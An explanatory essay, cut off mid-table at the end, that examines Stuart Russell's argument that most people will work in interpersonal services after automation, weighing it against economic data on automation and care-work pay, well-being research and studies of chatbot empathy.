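# Stuart Russell's proposal for an economy of interpersonal services after automation

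## From Keynes's 1930 essay to Russell's forecast that most routine work will end

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI) with Peter Norvig. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is mostly about keeping very capable machines under human control, but part of chapter 4 discusses a nearer-term problem, job losses. Russell expects machines to take over most routine work, both physical and mental. He argues that most people will then earn a living from interpersonal services, which only humans can provide or which people prefer humans to provide.

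Russell's argument is about economics, but he is not an economist. He describes himself as "by no means qualified to opine" on the matter, though he also thinks it too important to leave entirely to economists. He starts from a 1930 essay by John Maynard Keynes and from a dispute, still open among economists, over whether machines create as much work as they destroy.

### Keynes's hundred-year forecast

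Keynes first gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as a talk to a few small societies in 1928, expanded it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and published it that October, during the slump. He set the slump aside and asked how people would live a century later. He warned of a "new disease", technological unemployment, in which people lose jobs because industry finds ways to save labour faster than it finds new uses for it. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, distinguishes this from the unemployment that slumps cause, which Keynes tackled six years later in his *General Theory*.

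Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and saw it as a sign that humanity was solving its economic problem. By "temporary" he meant that the need for work would shrink until a shortage of jobs was no longer a misfortune. He did not expect displaced workers to return to full-time jobs in the long run. Russell reads him the same way.

Keynes based his forecast on modest growth rates. Capital that grows 2% a year multiplies seven and a half times in a century, and he put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1% a year. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030, which requires annual growth of 1.4% to 2.1%. People could then satisfy their absolute needs, those they feel regardless of what their neighbours have. Most would still want some work, so Keynes suggested sharing out what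 remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Humanity would face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom and live "wisely and agreeably and well". This worried him because the rich of his day already had such leisure and, in his view, most of them had failed to use it well.

With about four years left until 2030, Keynes's forecast for incomes has held up, but his forecast for hours has not. Output per head in the United States and Britain has passed four times its 1930 level, while a full-time job in either country still takes more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, a Project Syndicate commentary, calls the prediction about work "far off the mark". Keynes had made his forecast conditional on no important wars and no important increase in population. Both occurred, but that does not excuse the error,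 because incomes still grew as he foresaw, and people who could have afforded his short week did not take it.

A more likely explanation is in the essay itself. Keynes recognised relative needs as well as absolute ones. People feel relative needs only because satisfying them raises their standing above that of others, and Keynes accepted that these needs might be insatiable. If wants keep growing, people may always have something to sell one another, as long as machines cannot supply it more cheaply.

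### The housepainters

Russell explains how automation affects a single trade by imagining housepainters with wider and wider brushes, where the width represents the degree of automation. With a brush one hair wide, a tenth of a millimetre, painting a house takes thousands of person-years and nobody employs housepainters. At one millimetre, a handful paint delicate murals in the royal palace. At one centimetre, the nobility hire painters too. At ten centimetres, most homeowners can afford to have their houses painted inside and out, and thousands of painters find work. Rollers and spray guns, equivalent to a brush about a metre wide, lower the price considerably further, but most people who want a painted house already have one, so the number of painters falls slightly. When one person manages a hundred painting robots, the equivalent of a brush a hundred metres wide, painting a house takes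 an hour and very few painters are left.

Russell credits the mathematics of this curve to the economist James Bessen, whose chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) has a very simple model. Let A be output per worker, w the wage and L the number of workers. Competition drives the price down to the labour cost of each unit, p = w/A. Workers produce what customers demand at that price, D(p), so L = D(p)/A. Now suppose that demand has a constant price elasticity e, meaning that a 1% cut in price raises the quantity people buy by about e%. At a given wage, demand is then proportional to A^e. Dividing by A gives the result:

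L is proportional to A^(e−1)

Doubling productivity raises employment by about 41% if e is 1.5, cuts it by about 29% if e is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if e is 1.

With a constant elasticity e, employment can only keep rising or keep falling. Russell's hump needs an elasticity that starts above 1 and drops below it as the price falls, with employment peaking where e equals 1. Bessen expects this pattern because buyers have many possible uses for a product and value them differently. Most of those uses aren't worth paying for at a high price, so a price cut adds many new ones, until the price is so low that few are left to add. If the values follow an exponential distribution, a common one, elasticity is proportional to price, and one can calculate the whole employment curve. At a tenth of the productivity that gives peak employment, the trade has about 0.1% of its peak jobs. At ten times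 that productivity it still has 25%, and at a hundred times under 3%.

Bessen's estimates for three American industries show the same decline in elasticity:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Employment later fell, from over 300,000 production workers in broadwoven textiles in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition accounts for part of the decline.

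Russell says that in the long run most industries will end up at the far right of the curve. Bessen limits his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, because markets may saturate after that and because his model covers machines that help workers, not machines that replace them completely. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he expected that AI might completely replace many more occupations, and the elasticity of demand would not help workers in that case.

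### Compensation effects

The curve describes one trade. Whether a whole economy runs short of work depends on compensation effects, the ways in which automation creates jobs elsewhere. Russell illustrates these with housepainters. Building the robots creates jobs, but there must be fewer builders than displaced painters, or robot painting would cost more than human painting and nobody would buy the robots. (Strictly, this limits the builders' total earnings, but it also limits their number unless they earn much less than painters.) People also have their houses painted a little more often when painting is cheaper. And households that spend less on painting can spend more on other things, which supports jobs in other industries.

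Russell calls attempts to measure these effects "generally inconclusive". Six years later, Liu et al. (2025) still found only limited systematic evidence on long-run effects. Russell's own doubts begin with pay. He cites the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who argue in *The Second Machine Age* that automation has been shifting income from labour to the owners of capital for several decades. His chart of American data shows wages and productivity rising together from 1947 to 1973, after which wages stagnated while productivity roughly doubled. Brynjolfsson and McAfee call this the Great Decoupling. The wage series covers only workers in goods-producing industries, so it leaves out most of the modern workforce. The chart is also evidence about who gets the gains from technology, not about how many people have jobs.

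On the number of jobs, Russell relies on a sentence from a 2019 *New York Times* article, which said that over forty years jobs fell in every industry that introduced productivity-enhancing technology. The sentence overstates the findings it summarised, from *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* by the economists Autor and Salomons (2018). Using data on 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007, they found that industries with faster productivity growth lost employment relative to other industries. In post and telecommunications, however, hours worked rose by 0.5% a year while productivity grew by about 3% a year.

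More important for Russell's argument is their result for the economy as a whole, which he does not report. Autor and Salomons measured technical progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. To keep local accidents out of the measure, they took each industry's productivity growth from the same industry in other countries. They then added up the effects on employment:

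| Channel | Effect on employment, log points a year |
|---|---|
| Within the industry that becomes more productive | −0.22 |
| In industries that buy its cheaper output | +0.35 |
| In industries that supply it | +0.05 |
| Through higher incomes and spending generally | +0.30 |
| Net | +0.48 |

Over 37 years, the direct losses in the first line amount to about 8% of jobs, but compensation effects more than offset them, for a net gain of about 18 log points, or nearly 20%. The estimates imply that productivity growth still cut labour's share of income by about 10%, from roughly 67% of value added to 61%. These results support Russell on how the gains are divided but go against him on the number of jobs.

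The size of the employment gain is less certain than its direction. In an earlier paper, *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* (2017), Autor and Salomons used output per worker as their main measure. A 10% rise in an industry's productivity went with a 2.5% fall in that industry's employment, while a 10% rise across a country went with about 2% more national employment over the next few years. They estimated that the net contribution of productivity growth to employment was only a few percentage points over three decades, and found that employment mostly followed population. Neither paper separates the effects of AI or robots from those of other kinds of progress, and the main data end in 2007. Autor and Salomons say that the relationship could worsen.

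Russell thinks most routine work will end, and his reason is what happened to horses. He borrows a scene from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in which two horses discuss the combustion engine in 1900. One expects new jobs for horses, because new jobs had always followed earlier inventions such as the wheel and the plough. Engines then became cheaper than a horse's upkeep, and most horses became pet food. The equivalent for people is a wage below the poverty line. When machines took over physical labour, displaced workers could sell mental labour instead, and Russell asks what they will have left to sell when machines do that too.

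One weakness of the comparison is that people, unlike horses, are customers as well as workers, which is a large part of why employment has kept pace with population. But their spending creates jobs only when it buys something that takes human labour to produce. If machines also do the new jobs, the most important compensation effect fails, and no study of the years before 2007 can rule that out. I think the disagreement is about what people will buy from other people, not about the historical record.

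### The book's forecasts for single occupations

Optimists often cite bank tellers. Quartz (2026) retells Bessen's argument that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks could open more of them and still needed tellers. Russell accepts that the number of American tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010, but replies that the population grew by 50% and the financial sector by over 400% in the same years, so cash machines may not have caused any of the increase. He adds that about 100,000 tellers lost their jobs between 2010 and 2016, and that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected another 40,000 job losses by 2026.

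The first of those figures looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers in 2010, according to an archived edition of its *Tellers* page, and 502,700 in 2016, according to a careers site's copy of the later *Tellers* forecast, a fall of about 57,000. The forecast was far too low. The bureau projected a loss of 41,800 jobs between 2016 and 2026, but only 339,200 tellers remained by 2025, according to its *Tellers* page of August 2026. The actual loss was therefore about 163,500, nearly four times the forecast with a year still to run. Russell was right that teller jobs would decline and, if anything, too cautious about how much. The bureau now expects a further 13% decline by 2035.

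Russell cites a projected 13% fall, from 2016 to 2026, in the number of insurance underwriters per head of population, as software speeds up their work deciding whether to accept applications for cover. The careers site's *Job Outlook for Insurance Underwriters* gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline forecast as a 5% drop from 104,100 jobs. Russell presumably got 13% by adjusting for population growth of about 9% over the decade. The bureau's *Insurance Underwriters* page, in an edition with pay data for May 2023, gives 125,500 jobs, about a fifth more than in 2016. The bureau still projects a 2% decline over the following decade.

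Two occupations are a small sample, and Russell took both forecasts from the bureau, but they show that a plausible story about software is a poor guide to timing. That matters for his much bolder general forecast. He considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that within a few decades machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people. He counts work as routine if a firm could outsource it, since outsourcing already means dividing a job into tasks that someone can do without knowing the context. By that test, the exposed work includes much of customer service, legal work and ordinary programming, as well as the driving jobs of about 3.5 million American truckers.

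When machines take over the routine part of a job, the remaining work may not employ many people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, expects improved cash machines to leave tellers with only the most complex customer service, and banks to need fewer tellers as a result.

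## The 2019 proposal: paid work in helping others live well

Governments often propose to retrain displaced workers as data scientists or robot engineers. Russell thinks there would be too few of these jobs, because the world might need five or ten million such workers, while about a billion jobs are at risk. He calls data science "a very tiny lifeboat for a giant cruise ship". The image came from a conversation with Yong Ying-I, the head of Singapore's Public Service Division, who agreed that it applied to the world as a whole but said Singapore was small enough to fit in the lifeboat.

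Everyone else needs a different destination, and Russell proposes interpersonal services. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Within a few decades, machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people. (Forecast)
2. Most people will be better off with something useful to do, even when machines produce nearly all goods and services. (Value judgement, resting on a claim about psychology)
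3. Some services can come only from humans, or people prefer to get them from humans, and this will stay true. (Observation about the present, plus a forecast)
4. Most people will therefore work in interpersonal services. (Forecast)
5. High pay and high status usually follow value added, meaning how much a service improves the recipient's life. (Generalisation about today's economy)
6. Adding a lot of value reliably takes knowledge that works. (Generalisation)
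7. For the mind and for happiness, that knowledge is mostly missing, but research can build it. (Observation, plus a forecast)
8. Societies should start rebuilding education and research now. (Value judgement)

Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three, although Russell introduces it with the word "inevitably". Those steps identify the kind of work that would be left for people, but they don't establish that there would be enough of it for most people, or that it would pay a living wage, which depends on how much of it customers want and can afford. The argument also depends heavily on step 2, because without it people could live on what the machines produce.

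### Basic income and the need to strive

Modern supporters of Keynes's vision mostly favour a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every adult, whether or not they work. Governments would fund it through value-added taxes or taxes on income from capital. Anyone who wanted a higher standard of living could take a job without losing the payment. Russell notes that UBI's supporters range from the free-market Adam Smith Institute to the Green Party. Some people see UBI as a version of paradise, while others see it as an admission that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute.

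Russell thinks the truth lies somewhere in between and depends on human psychology. Keynes had contrasted "purposive" people, who always look to future rewards rather than present ones, with "delightful" people, who can enjoy things directly. He regarded striving as a habit that countless generations had bred into ordinary people, and he expected it to fade. In Russell's view, UBI assumes that the great majority of people are already the delightful kind. He suspects that striving is part of being human, and that lasting fulfilment comes from pursuing a purpose against obstacles, as in climbing Everest rather than taking a helicopter to the top.

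The Everest example supports striving much better than it supports employment. Nobody needs Everest climbed, and most climbers pay a great deal to do it. People living on a UBI could also strive, whether by climbing mountains, raising children or running a choir. Russell's case for paid work further requires that many people want to do something others value enough to pay for. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it. He doesn't reject UBI outright, and it fits fairly well with his proposal, since people with a secure income could afford more lessons, therapy and company from one another.

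### Selling the art of life

Russell's examples of people who already do interpersonal work are psychotherapists, executive coaches, tutors, counsellors, companions, and those who look after children and the elderly. He dislikes the usual name for these jobs, the "caring professions", because it flatters the people who give care and makes those who receive it sound dependent and helpless. He turns instead to Keynes, who wrote in his essay that the peoples able to enjoy abundance when it comes will be those who can "cultivate into a fuller perfection, the art of life itself". Russell adds that everyone needs help learning this art, and that such help is a matter of growth. He expects an increasing need for people who can inspire others and teach them to appreciate and create, whether in music, conversation, gardening, wine or video games.

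In the same sentence, Keynes also praises those who "do not sell themselves for the means of life". Russell quotes these words, yet under his proposal most people would earn their living by selling help with the art of life. Keynes was imagining people who had largely stopped needing wages, but Russell's workers still need them, so Russell has to explain why work that now pays badly would one day pay well.

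Russell explains this by comparing childcare with orthopaedic surgery. Childcare brings low income and low status, in part because "we don't really know how to do it". Some carers are naturally good at it, but many aren't. People hire teenagers to babysit for five dollars an hour, but nobody would hire them as surgeons. Surgeons train for years and draw on centuries of research into the body. Russell says long training alone doesn't explain their high pay, which also depends on the fact that what they have learned works and people with broken bones get better. On this argument, an equally reliable science of bringing up children should raise the pay of those who practise it.

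The comparison leaves out supply. Medical schools, training posts and licences limit the number of surgeons, while almost anyone can mind a child. A service can be extremely valuable and still cheap if many people offer it, just as water is cheap where it is plentiful. This poses a problem for step 4, because workers can't be scarce in an occupation that employs most of the workforce.

### Why care work pays badly

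Social scientists have studied the low pay of care work for decades, and their definition of care work is close to what Russell has in mind. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001) defines it as any face-to-face service that develops the recipient's capabilities, such as health, knowledge or emotional skills. This definition covers professors and therapists as well as nursery workers.

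England and colleagues used a survey that followed 10,670 young Americans from 1982 to 1993, and measured how each person's hourly wage changed when they entered or left care work. They controlled for education, experience, the skill the job demanded and the share of women doing it. Care work still paid men 5% less and women 10% less than other work would have. In childcare the penalty was 12% for men and 41% for women. It was largest for self-employed women, most of them mothers who took in other children while minding their own. Because they compared the same person's wages in different jobs, low ability or a general reluctance to bargain can't explain the gap.

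That sample included only workers under 36, but newer data for workers of all ages also show a penalty. In *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (2025), Liepmann and Hegewisch found that from 2015 to 2024, Americans in health, education and social assistance earned about 16% less than comparable workers in business services such as finance, although they had slightly more education on average.

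Restricted entry accounts for some of the differences. Nurses were an exception in England and colleagues' data, earning more than their skills and experience predicted. This may be because nurses need licences, or because public insurance pays for much of their work. But licences help some workers more than others. Bae, Kleiner and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality*, found that between 1983 and 2019 the extra pay from a licence rose in high-paid occupations but not in low-paid ones, and fell for women relative to men.

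Pay differences within medicine are a problem for Russell's explanation. American orthopaedists earned on average more than twice as much as family doctors in 2021, according to survey figures in Folbre, Gautham and Smith (2023), *Gender Inequality, Bargaining, and Pay in Care Services in the United States*. Yet family doctors also train for years and rely on the same centuries of research. Folbre and colleagues attribute the difference partly to politics, which influences what public insurers pay for each treatment, and partly to measurement, since it is fairly easy to tell whether a doctor did a good job when the diagnosis is clear and the treatment is an operation.

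Another difficulty is that the people who most need care often can't pay for it. Children are the extreme case, so parents or taxpayers have to pay, and what they can spare depends on their means and generosity. England and colleagues connect this with an argument by the economist William Baumol. A teacher can't teach many more children at once than fifty years ago, but schools have to compete for staff with industries where output per worker has grown enormously. Teaching therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If buyers can't afford the higher price, they go without or the workers' pay falls behind.

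Much of the benefit of care also goes to people who never pay the carer. A good teacher makes pupils more productive, which helps their future employers and increases the taxes they will pay. Folbre (2017), in *The Care Penalty and Gender Inequality*, cites an estimate by Raj Chetty and colleagues that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one adds over $250,000 to the present value of the students' lifetime income, which is more than any teacher earns in a year. This is the most damaging evidence against step 5, because the value is large and economists have estimated it in dollars, yet pay hasn't risen to match.

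Carers also have little bargaining power. Folbre calls them "prisoners of love", who can't credibly threaten to leave a child or patient who depends on them. Employers may even see willingness to accept low pay as a sign of dedication. Many economists would say that care workers accept lower wages because they find the work rewarding. England and colleagues agree that this may be part of the explanation, but point out that every job, including science and motor racing, attracts people who like it.

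Another explanation for low pay in care work is that employers and the public undervalue it because they associate it with women, as England and Folbre (1999) argued in *The Cost of Caring*. In Liepmann and Hegewisch's data, each additional percentage point in the share of women in an occupation goes with about 0.2% lower annual pay, for men as well as women. At that rate, an occupation that is 90% female pays about 8% less than an otherwise similar one that is evenly split. This can't be the whole explanation, because England and colleagues still found a care penalty of 10% for women and 5% for men after adjusting for the share of women in each job. Without that adjustment, the penalties were 12% and 8%.

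### Whether better knowledge would raise pay

American childcare offers a rough test, since states have spent decades trying to professionalise it. *Child care pay still lags despite decades of policy change* (Sadowski, 2026) compares the early 1990s with 2020–2025. The share of childcare workers with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 20% to 32%, and their average hourly pay rose from $14.25 to $22.15 in 2025 dollars. Sadowski attributes the pay rise mainly to better qualifications. But the gap between the average woman's pay and the average childcare worker's grew from $20,000 a year to $28,000. Childcare workers did gain on other low-wage workers, though they still earn about $8,000 a year less.

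Russell could fairly object that having a degree isn't the same as having knowledge that works, but differences between countries are harder for him to explain. A study of 25 countries, which one of its authors summarises in Bocconi University's *Poorly Paid Care Workers*, found a much larger pay penalty for care work in the United States than in Finland or Denmark. Research on child development is available in all three countries, so differences in knowledge probably don't explain much of the gap.

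Russell's argument can still be defended, since he says only that pay "usually" follows value and that ignorance explains the low pay of childcare "in part". Several of the other causes also stem partly from a lack of knowledge. Parents who can't tell an excellent nursery worker from an average one have little reason to pay more for the excellent one, and voters are reluctant to fund benefits they can't see. A science that made results predictable would let good practitioners show the value of their work, as surgeons can.

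Liepmann and Hegewisch's figures on skills lend this some support. They scored occupations on how much social skill each demands, such as negotiating or reading other people's reactions. A one-standard-deviation rise in that score went with 5.8% higher pay in business services and 2.3% higher pay in care, though the care estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or a figure as high as in business. Cognitive skills, such as analysing information, went with substantially higher pay in both. If a science of well-being turned what is now a personal knack into that kind of expertise, employers might start to pay for it.

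Better knowledge would probably raise pay in some of this work, but not by itself, because much also depends on who the customer is. Executive coaches sell to people with money who keep most of the benefit, so proof that coaching works could raise fees quickly. Nursery workers serve children, and much of the benefit comes decades later and goes to strangers, so proof that their work helps would have to persuade taxpayers to pay more for it.

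### Happiness as an engineering discipline

Russell admits that it sounds odd to make happiness an engineering discipline, but thinks the conclusion is inevitable. He wants basic research into how minds work, cognitively and emotionally, and training programmes that turn the results into credentialed professions. His examples are "life architects", who would help clients plan the overall shape of their lives, and experts in curiosity or personal resilience. He says these professionals need be no more "woo-woo" than bridge designers if they have real science behind them. He also cites Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, who wants universities to teach and study "humanics". Russell expects the research and training to take decades, and expects machines to take over routine work in about the same time, so even on his own forecasts the new professions might arrive late.

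His example of ignorance is the teaching of reading, where rival camps have fought what he calls a "Hundred Years' Literacy War". Rudolf Flesch's *Why Johnny Can't Read* made the dispute famous in 1955 by attacking lessons that taught children to recognise whole words. But researchers had answered much of the central question well before 2019. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, which the US Congress had asked to review the research, pooled 38 studies and concluded that systematic phonics, which teaches children how letters represent sounds, works better than little or no phonics.

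Schools were slower to change. Mississippi overhauled its reading policy in 2013, retrained its teachers and began to hold back children who couldn't read well enough at the end of third grade. Its fourth-graders rose from second-last among the states in the national reading test to the top ten in 2024. Researchers still argue about how much of the gain comes from holding back weak readers. Even so, the result is encouraging for step 7, because ordinary teachers learned an effective method within about a decade. It is less encouraging for step 5, because Mississippi's teachers remained among the worst paid in the country throughout.

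Well-being research still needs stronger evidence. In 2023 the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn reviewed the five strategies for happiness that the media recommend most often: gratitude, sociability, mindfulness, exercise and time in nature. They concluded that there was too little evidence to justify promoting these strategies. As Nautilus reported, the media had relied on studies from before psychology's replication crisis, which began around 2011, when psychologists realised that many published findings could not be replicated. One cause was that researchers could try different analyses until one gave a positive result. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, is meant to prevent this.

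Other researchers thought Folk and Dunn were too harsh. In *Strength of evidence for five happiness strategies*, Puterman, Zieff and Stoner (2024) called Folk and Dunn's conclusions "premature and misleading" and criticised their definition of happiness and choice of studies. Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that a lack of preregistration doesn't make a good study bad, and that researchers can combine small studies to estimate an effect.

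Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pooled 183 trials with 22,811 adults in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*. Mindfulness, yoga, exercise and several psychological exercises raised well-being by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with doing nothing, which would give the average participant higher well-being than about two-thirds of the comparison group. The result was similar when they excluded the weakest trials. But they rated 60% of the trials at high risk of bias and only 7% at low risk, and too few trials had followed people for long enough to show whether the gains last.

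Preregistered and very large studies tend to find less benefit. Dunn told Scientific American that if the strategies she and Folk examined in a later review were a diet, people might lose about four pounds. Their findings support UBI more than they support life architects. They found no clear benefit from meditation, volunteering or random acts of kindness, but strong evidence that people who are short of money become happier when they are given some.

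Gratitude is the best-studied case. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested six brief exercises on 10,696 people in 34 countries. Positive mood rose immediately by 0.37 standard deviations, but life satisfaction by only 0.12. Results varied so much between countries that only the improvement in mood could be expected in a randomly chosen country. One of the researchers told Agência FAPESP that the exercises had little impact in Norway and Japan. *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that the benefit of writing a gratitude letter typically fades within weeks unless people make a habit of it.

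Russell's standard is the ability to add value to people's lives in "consistent, predictable ways". Well-being research still falls far short of that, with modest average gains that vary between places and may not last. Wilkie and colleagues also found no sign that the method of delivery mattered, such as whether an intervention was in person, online or self-guided. They were comparing different trials, so they could have missed a real difference. But if a gratitude diary works as well from a leaflet as from a professional, even better knowledge of what makes people happy might not create many jobs.

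Some critics object to the goal as well as the evidence. Mark Fabian, a well-being researcher at the University of Warwick, argues in *Taking happiness seriously* (2023) that happiness is a bad definition of well-being and that a fixation on randomised trials harms the study of well-being. Fabian also thinks mood, which researchers can measure fairly well, plays a big role in well-being but isn't the same thing. A monk, an entrepreneur and a parent of five may not agree on what a good life is in the way that engineers can agree on whether a bridge is standing. A life architect who optimised all three lives for the same score would be imposing someone else's idea of a good life on at least two of them.

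Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill would add that people learn how to live partly by making their own choices, including bad ones. This concern is smaller when clients hire the expert freely and set their own aims, as they do with an ordinary architect, but it grows once there are credentials. A licence for advice on living would let an official body decide who counts as wise, and would leave friends, grandparents and clergy unlicensed. It would also keep out some of the people Russell is trying to find work for.

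## Russell's talks and workshops after the book, and the challenge of machine empathy

Russell's proposal depends on customers still wanting services from people even when software can apply the same science of well-being for less money. Better knowledge of well-being can't guarantee that preference, so he needs a separate reason for step 3 of his argument, the claim that some services will stay human.

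### Imitation humans

The reason he gives in the book is shared experience. Nearly everyone knows what it is like to hit a thumb with a hammer or love someone who doesn't love them back, so people can predict how others will feel and react. Russell argues that if being human is what people have to sell, building imitation humans "seems like a bad idea".

He also thinks people are easy to fool. Alan Turing hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, and expected the results to be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. Research groups built lifelike robots anyway, such as JiaJia and Geminoid DK. Russell calls them dishonest as commercial products because they appeal directly to the emotions and bypass conscious awareness. Most people could switch off a faulty grey box even while it squawked in protest, but would find it much harder to switch off a machine with a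 face. He worries most about small children in the care of machines that seem to love them but don't. He would prefer robots with four legs and two arms, like centaurs.

The machines that people now confide in are mostly chatbots, which have no body, so a centaur's legs would make no difference to them. James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, raised the more relevant objection in the institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, a conversation with Russell. When Russell said that people would still have their humanity to offer, or what some call empathy, Manyika replied that machines could mimic it. Russell answered that they "don't know what it's like". He said that a poet can read a poem back to sense how it will feel to someone else, whereas a machine might learn to tell jokes from non-jokes by studying five million of each but still wouldn't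 find any of them funny.

Manyika then said that some people expect automated systems to show empathy much better than humans do. Russell accepted that machines can simulate empathy, but said that part of what he values is "that you actually care, not that you appear to care".

Experiments can test the remark about poems and jokes by comparing replies, because it is a claim about skill. The remark about caring concerns what people want, and it could hold even if machines became far more skilful than any therapist. Caring is also a demanding standard for human workers. A therapist with thirty clients may care about some of them and only pretend to care about the rest, and clients can't always tell which group they are in.

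### How people respond to machine empathy

The evidence on skill goes against Russell, at least in writing. Howcroft and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of chatbots with that of doctors and other health workers. Pooling 13 of them gave the chatbots an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen professional's reply about 73% of the time. The raters often weren't the patients themselves, and they saw only text, so the comparison left out tone of voice, touch and everything else about meeting in person. On the other hand, the chatbots ran on ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, which newer models have long surpassed.

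People sometimes rate AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they know the source. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert human responders* (2025), Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments in which 556 people read about strangers' good and bad experiences and judged replies to them. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they were told who had written each reply and when the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

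In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written them. People who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as Russell would expect. When people wanted emotional contact, they consistently chose a human over an AI. Participants who suspected that a human had used AI to help write a reply also rated it lower.

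These findings are compatible, because Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, while Rubin and colleagues changed only the text's stated author. People do rate a reply lower when they think a machine wrote it, but a good enough reply can make up the difference. Russell is therefore right that many people value being cared about. But the experiments measured ratings and choices, not how much extra anyone would pay for a human. Someone who would choose a human at the same price might still settle for a machine that costs almost nothing and answers at any hour.

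Therapy is a harder test, because patients want to get better as well as to feel understood. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) reported a four-week trial of a chatbot called Therabot. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to the chatbot or to a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average and symptoms of anxiety by 31%. Depression symptoms improved by about 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations more than in the waiting-list group. Because the trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list, it can't show whether the chatbot does as well as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety. Users knew that Therabot was a machine but rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human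 therapist, which is awkward for Russell.

Many people also use chatbots for company. The American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. About two-thirds of the users found these conversations less satisfying than talking to friends, while about a third found them at least as satisfying.

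It is less clear whether a chatbot's company is good for users. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. If the harm is real, it supports Russell's advice to keep machines out of these roles, but not his forecast that humans will keep doing these jobs, which depends on what customers choose.

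### The World Economic Forum workshops

In April 2020 Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée, a senior adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger, launched the project Positive AI Economic Futures through the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, Russell and Bouée (2020) wrote that they started from the hypothesis that AI will eventually do the great majority of what people now call work. They feared that life on Earth would then feel like a cruise, with humans as mere passengers.

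On Radio Davos, a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell explained why he wanted to bring economists and science-fiction writers together. At a dinner in Davos in 2015, he had heard distinguished economists call technological unemployment the world's biggest economic problem and then propose private unemployment insurance as the remedy. He complained that economists "don't really invent things". Science-fiction writers do, he said, but the worlds they invent tend not to make sense as economies. He wanted the two groups to meet in person, but the pandemic moved the meetings online.

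More than 150 people took part in the workshops and interviews. Participants included the science-fiction writers Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons, Autor's co-author (Russell and Susskind, 2021, *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*). Workshop participants were asked what a positive future could look like, what economic arrangements it would need and what stood in the way. Interviews with 14 leading economists followed, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Russell led the final report with Daniel Susskind, an economist whose paper *What will remain for people to do* lists a preference for human-provided services as one of three limits on automation.

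The participants disagreed about what "work" would mean. One group wanted to free people from traditional jobs to explore, volunteer and improve themselves, usually supported by a UBI. They admitted that schools hardly prepare anyone for such a life. The other group regarded UBI as an admission of failure and expected people to earn a living from therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building. Russell and Susskind don't give the size of either group. Their account of the second group's view follows Russell's own book almost phrase for phrase in places, so it is weak evidence that others had reached his view independently. Their conclusion that both futures require a radical change in education and science is more useful, because it holds even if the jobs never appear.

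The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) contains six scenarios. Catenacci (2022), in *Positive AI Economic Futures*, and The Innovator's *Positive AI Futures And How To Get There* summarise the obstacles to them:

| Scenario | Possible policies | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
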